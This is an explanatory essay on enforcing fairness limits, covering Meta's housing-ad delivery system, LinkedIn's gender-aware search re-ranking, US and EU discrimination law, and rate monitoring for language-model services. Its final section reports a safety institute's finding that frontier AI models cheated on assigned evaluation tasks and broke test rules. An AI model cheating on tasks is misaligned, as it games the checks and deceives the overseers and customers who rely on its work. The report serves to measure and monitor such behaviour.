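A gap can close without more people from the neglected group seeing an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested this by buying ads. They ran two copies of each ad, each with a budget of $20 for one day. They labeled one copy as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabeled. Advertisers aren't allowed to run a housing ad without the label, so the ads were for products such as hair care, golf and university courses.

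The system reduced the gaps. The race gap exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but fell below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15. Gender gaps were mostly below 5% to begin with.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the system works. Imana and colleagues couldn't observe the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that the system had adjusted. The audiences of those ads were bound to be close to the estimate on average. But the test still shows that the system gave ads for very different products audiences with a similar racial mix, and that the audiences of the unadjusted copies were far from that mix.

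On average, ads reached 9.8% fewer people with the system on, and advertisers paid 12% more per person reached. For the hair product ad, which the researchers expected to reach mainly Black women without the system, both groups saw the ad less in four of six comparisons. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other didn't gain as many. This is called leveling down, and it resembles what happened with the shields that met an equal opportunity limit by rejecting nearly everyone.

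Other designs might avoid this. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 into four separate campaigns of $5, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In most comparisons this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Housing advertisers couldn't do this themselves, because Meta doesn't let them target by race or gender. Meta could do it for them, but would have to sort individual users by race, which its current design avoids.

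Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced that Meta had extended the system to US job and credit ads, where the settlement sets no targets. The system seems to have much less effect on those ads. Imana and colleagues found that 60% to 65% of the hair product ad's viewers were Black without the system, compared with about 43% when the ad was labeled as a housing ad and 55% to 60% when it was labeled as a job or credit ad.

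### Loopholes in the targets

The settlement counts impressions instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal shares of the impressions. If the eligible audience is also evenly split between men and women, the measured gender gap is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women saw the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached.

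Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet the race target while leaving the largest 19% of ads uncorrected. To estimate how much this would matter, Imana and colleagues looked at nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes data. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. They found no evidence that Meta excludes large ads, but the compliance figures wouldn't show it if Meta did.

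The review would not necessarily do so either. Guidehouse recalculated the gaps from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly Meta's results each time. This confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. Buying test ads, as Imana and colleagues did, would provide an independent check.

### LinkedIn's search results

LinkedIn had already deployed a program to enforce a different requirement, on the gender mix of its search results. Recruiters pay to search its members for job candidates, and they look mostly at the top of the list. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the program reorders the results so that the gender mix near the top resembles that of all the candidates who match the search.

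If a group makes up a share p of the matching candidates, the program aims to include at least pk (rounded down) and at most pk (rounded up) of its members in the first k results. It fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the program picks that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise it picks the best remaining candidate among all groups still below their maximum.

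Suppose 40% of the matching candidates are women, but every man scores higher than every woman. The first two places go to men. The third goes to the highest-scoring woman, because 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which rounds down to at least one woman in the top three. The fourth goes to a man and the fifth to a woman, because the top five must include two women. This is an anytime requirement, except that it applies at every position in a list instead of at every moment. The count restarts with each search, so no shortfall builds up over time.

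In a live test, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no statistically significant change in LinkedIn's business measures. LinkedIn then introduced the program for all users of its recruiting tool worldwide. The increase in representative results is expected, since the program enforces them by design, and it doesn't guarantee that hiring will be representative too. The result for business measures is more useful, because it suggests that recruiters didn't find the reordered lists much worse.

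LinkedIn's published approach has since changed. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) separates two aims that the re-ranking had combined. The first is for AI models to treat people equally, so that a given score means the same for every group. The second is for the product as a whole to give people fair access to opportunities, which the company can pursue in other ways. A model can meet the first aim and still produce lists with very different numbers of men and women. LinkedIn hasn't made clear whether the 2019 program is still in use.

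### Yearly checks

US employment law has an aggregate test called the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in guidelines issued in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines tell employers to check for adverse impact at least once a year, but only for groups that make up at least 2% of the local labor force or of the relevant workforce. An employer can defend a ratio below 80% by showing that its selection method is job-related, and a higher ratio doesn't rule out a lawsuit.

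This flexibility makes sense because small samples often fail by chance. If every applicant in two groups of 50 has a 50% chance of selection, one group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the other's about a quarter of the time.

In New York City, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate, or its rate of above-average scores, by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

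Both rules fit a monitor better than a shield, because they require someone to measure the rate at intervals but do not specify what the employer should do if it is too low.

### Changing a decision because of group membership

An employer in the United States that tried to fix a low ratio with a shield would probably break the law. Turning a recommended acceptance into a rejection because the applicant belongs to group A is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a trait such as race or sex. This is true even if the shield's purpose is to prevent disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others.

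The Supreme Court addressed this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded the results of promotion exams for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones, and the city feared a lawsuit. The Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful. An employer may take such a step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a large statistical gap isn't enough. A shield acts on a statistical gap alone, so it would almost never meet this standard.

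A separate provision from 1991 bans employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. In 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't face a higher burden of proof when they sue for discrimination. Applicants whom a shield rejects could therefore sue on the same terms as anyone else.

Outside mortgages, US rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about race, so a shield would have to work with estimates. A lender that estimated each applicant's race to change decisions would create evidence against itself.

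Employers have more freedom before they make decisions. In *Ricci*, the Court said they may consider how to design a test to give everyone a fair chance. They can therefore monitor acceptance rates and, if a gap appears between groups, look for a model that predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap. The new model would apply the same rule to everyone. Changing models this way is slower than using a shield and can't guarantee a limit in every run, but it is much easier to defend legally.

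Meta's system falls in between, because it changes individual auctions to balance groups but doesn't use any individual's race or gender to do it. Because Meta settled, no court has decided whether this difference matters. Meta's case is also easier because the system only decides who sees an ad, and nobody is entitled to see one. LinkedIn's program did use gender to order candidates, but it left the choice to the recruiter.

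A shield can be lawful if the trait it counts is a real job requirement. A customer service team that needs speakers of two languages can hire for both. But the employer would have to test each candidate's language skills rather than infer them from ethnicity.

### US policy since 2025

The federal government has retreated from enforcing rules about group outcomes. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases. In December 2025, the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal funds.

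An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers for disparate impact. States can also act, as Massachusetts did in the Earnest case in July 2025. But for many companies, a gap between groups is now less likely to bring a federal investigation, while correcting it with group-based decisions remains as risky as before. A settlement like Meta's, in which the government demands the correction, seems unlikely under this policy.

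### Sensitive data in Europe

European law creates a different obstacle by restricting the use of data on traits such as ethnicity and health. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Their providers may process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar exception for other AI systems.

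A shield could partly comply with the deletion rule, because it needs to keep only the updated counts after each decision. But it would still need data on every new applicant's group for as long as it runs. The exception seems better suited to developers who test and retrain a model.

Being allowed to use the data also doesn't make it lawful to treat people differently. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men for jobs in which women were underrepresented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that required employers to consider each candidate individually and allowed exceptions. A shield that automatically overturns decisions looks more like the first rule, and it may also favor a less qualified applicant. It would therefore probably be unlawful in hiring in Europe too, unless a person reviewed each case.

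### Language-model services

Companies that offer language models face fewer legal limits of this kind, since an error rate usually doesn't depend on anyone's race or sex. Yet they seldom enforce such rates, and mostly they or others only measure them.

Cheating on assigned tasks is one example. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests broke the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

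Customers can use these figures to choose a model, and developers can use them to improve the next one. But no leading provider appears to have announced a rule that automatically restricts a model already in use when its rate rises. Most of their automatic controls are simpler. Filters block individual requests or answers, and caps limit how many requests a customer can make or how much an agent can spend.

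Software can already act on a rate. Many websites, for example, automatically withdraw a software update if too many page requests fail after its release. Cheating is harder to detect than a failed request, because someone may have to read the whole run. The published rates also come from test scenarios, and a model may behave differently with real customers.

Low limits also take many checks to confirm. If a provider promised that a model would cheat in at most 1% of runs and the observed rate was 0.8%, confirming the promise with 95% confidence would take about 7,000 checked runs, using the Clopper–Pearson bound. A handful of runs would be enough to show that a model that cheats 60% of the time breaks the promise.

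It is also less clear what an enforcer should do when the cheating rate is too high. A lender can raise a low acceptance rate by accepting more people, but honest work on later tasks doesn't repair the damage from cheating on an earlier one. The provider would have to make future runs safer, for example by switching to another model or requiring a person to approve the results. Either step would affect every customer, including those whose tasks never led to cheating, so providers have a commercial reason to leave the decision to people.
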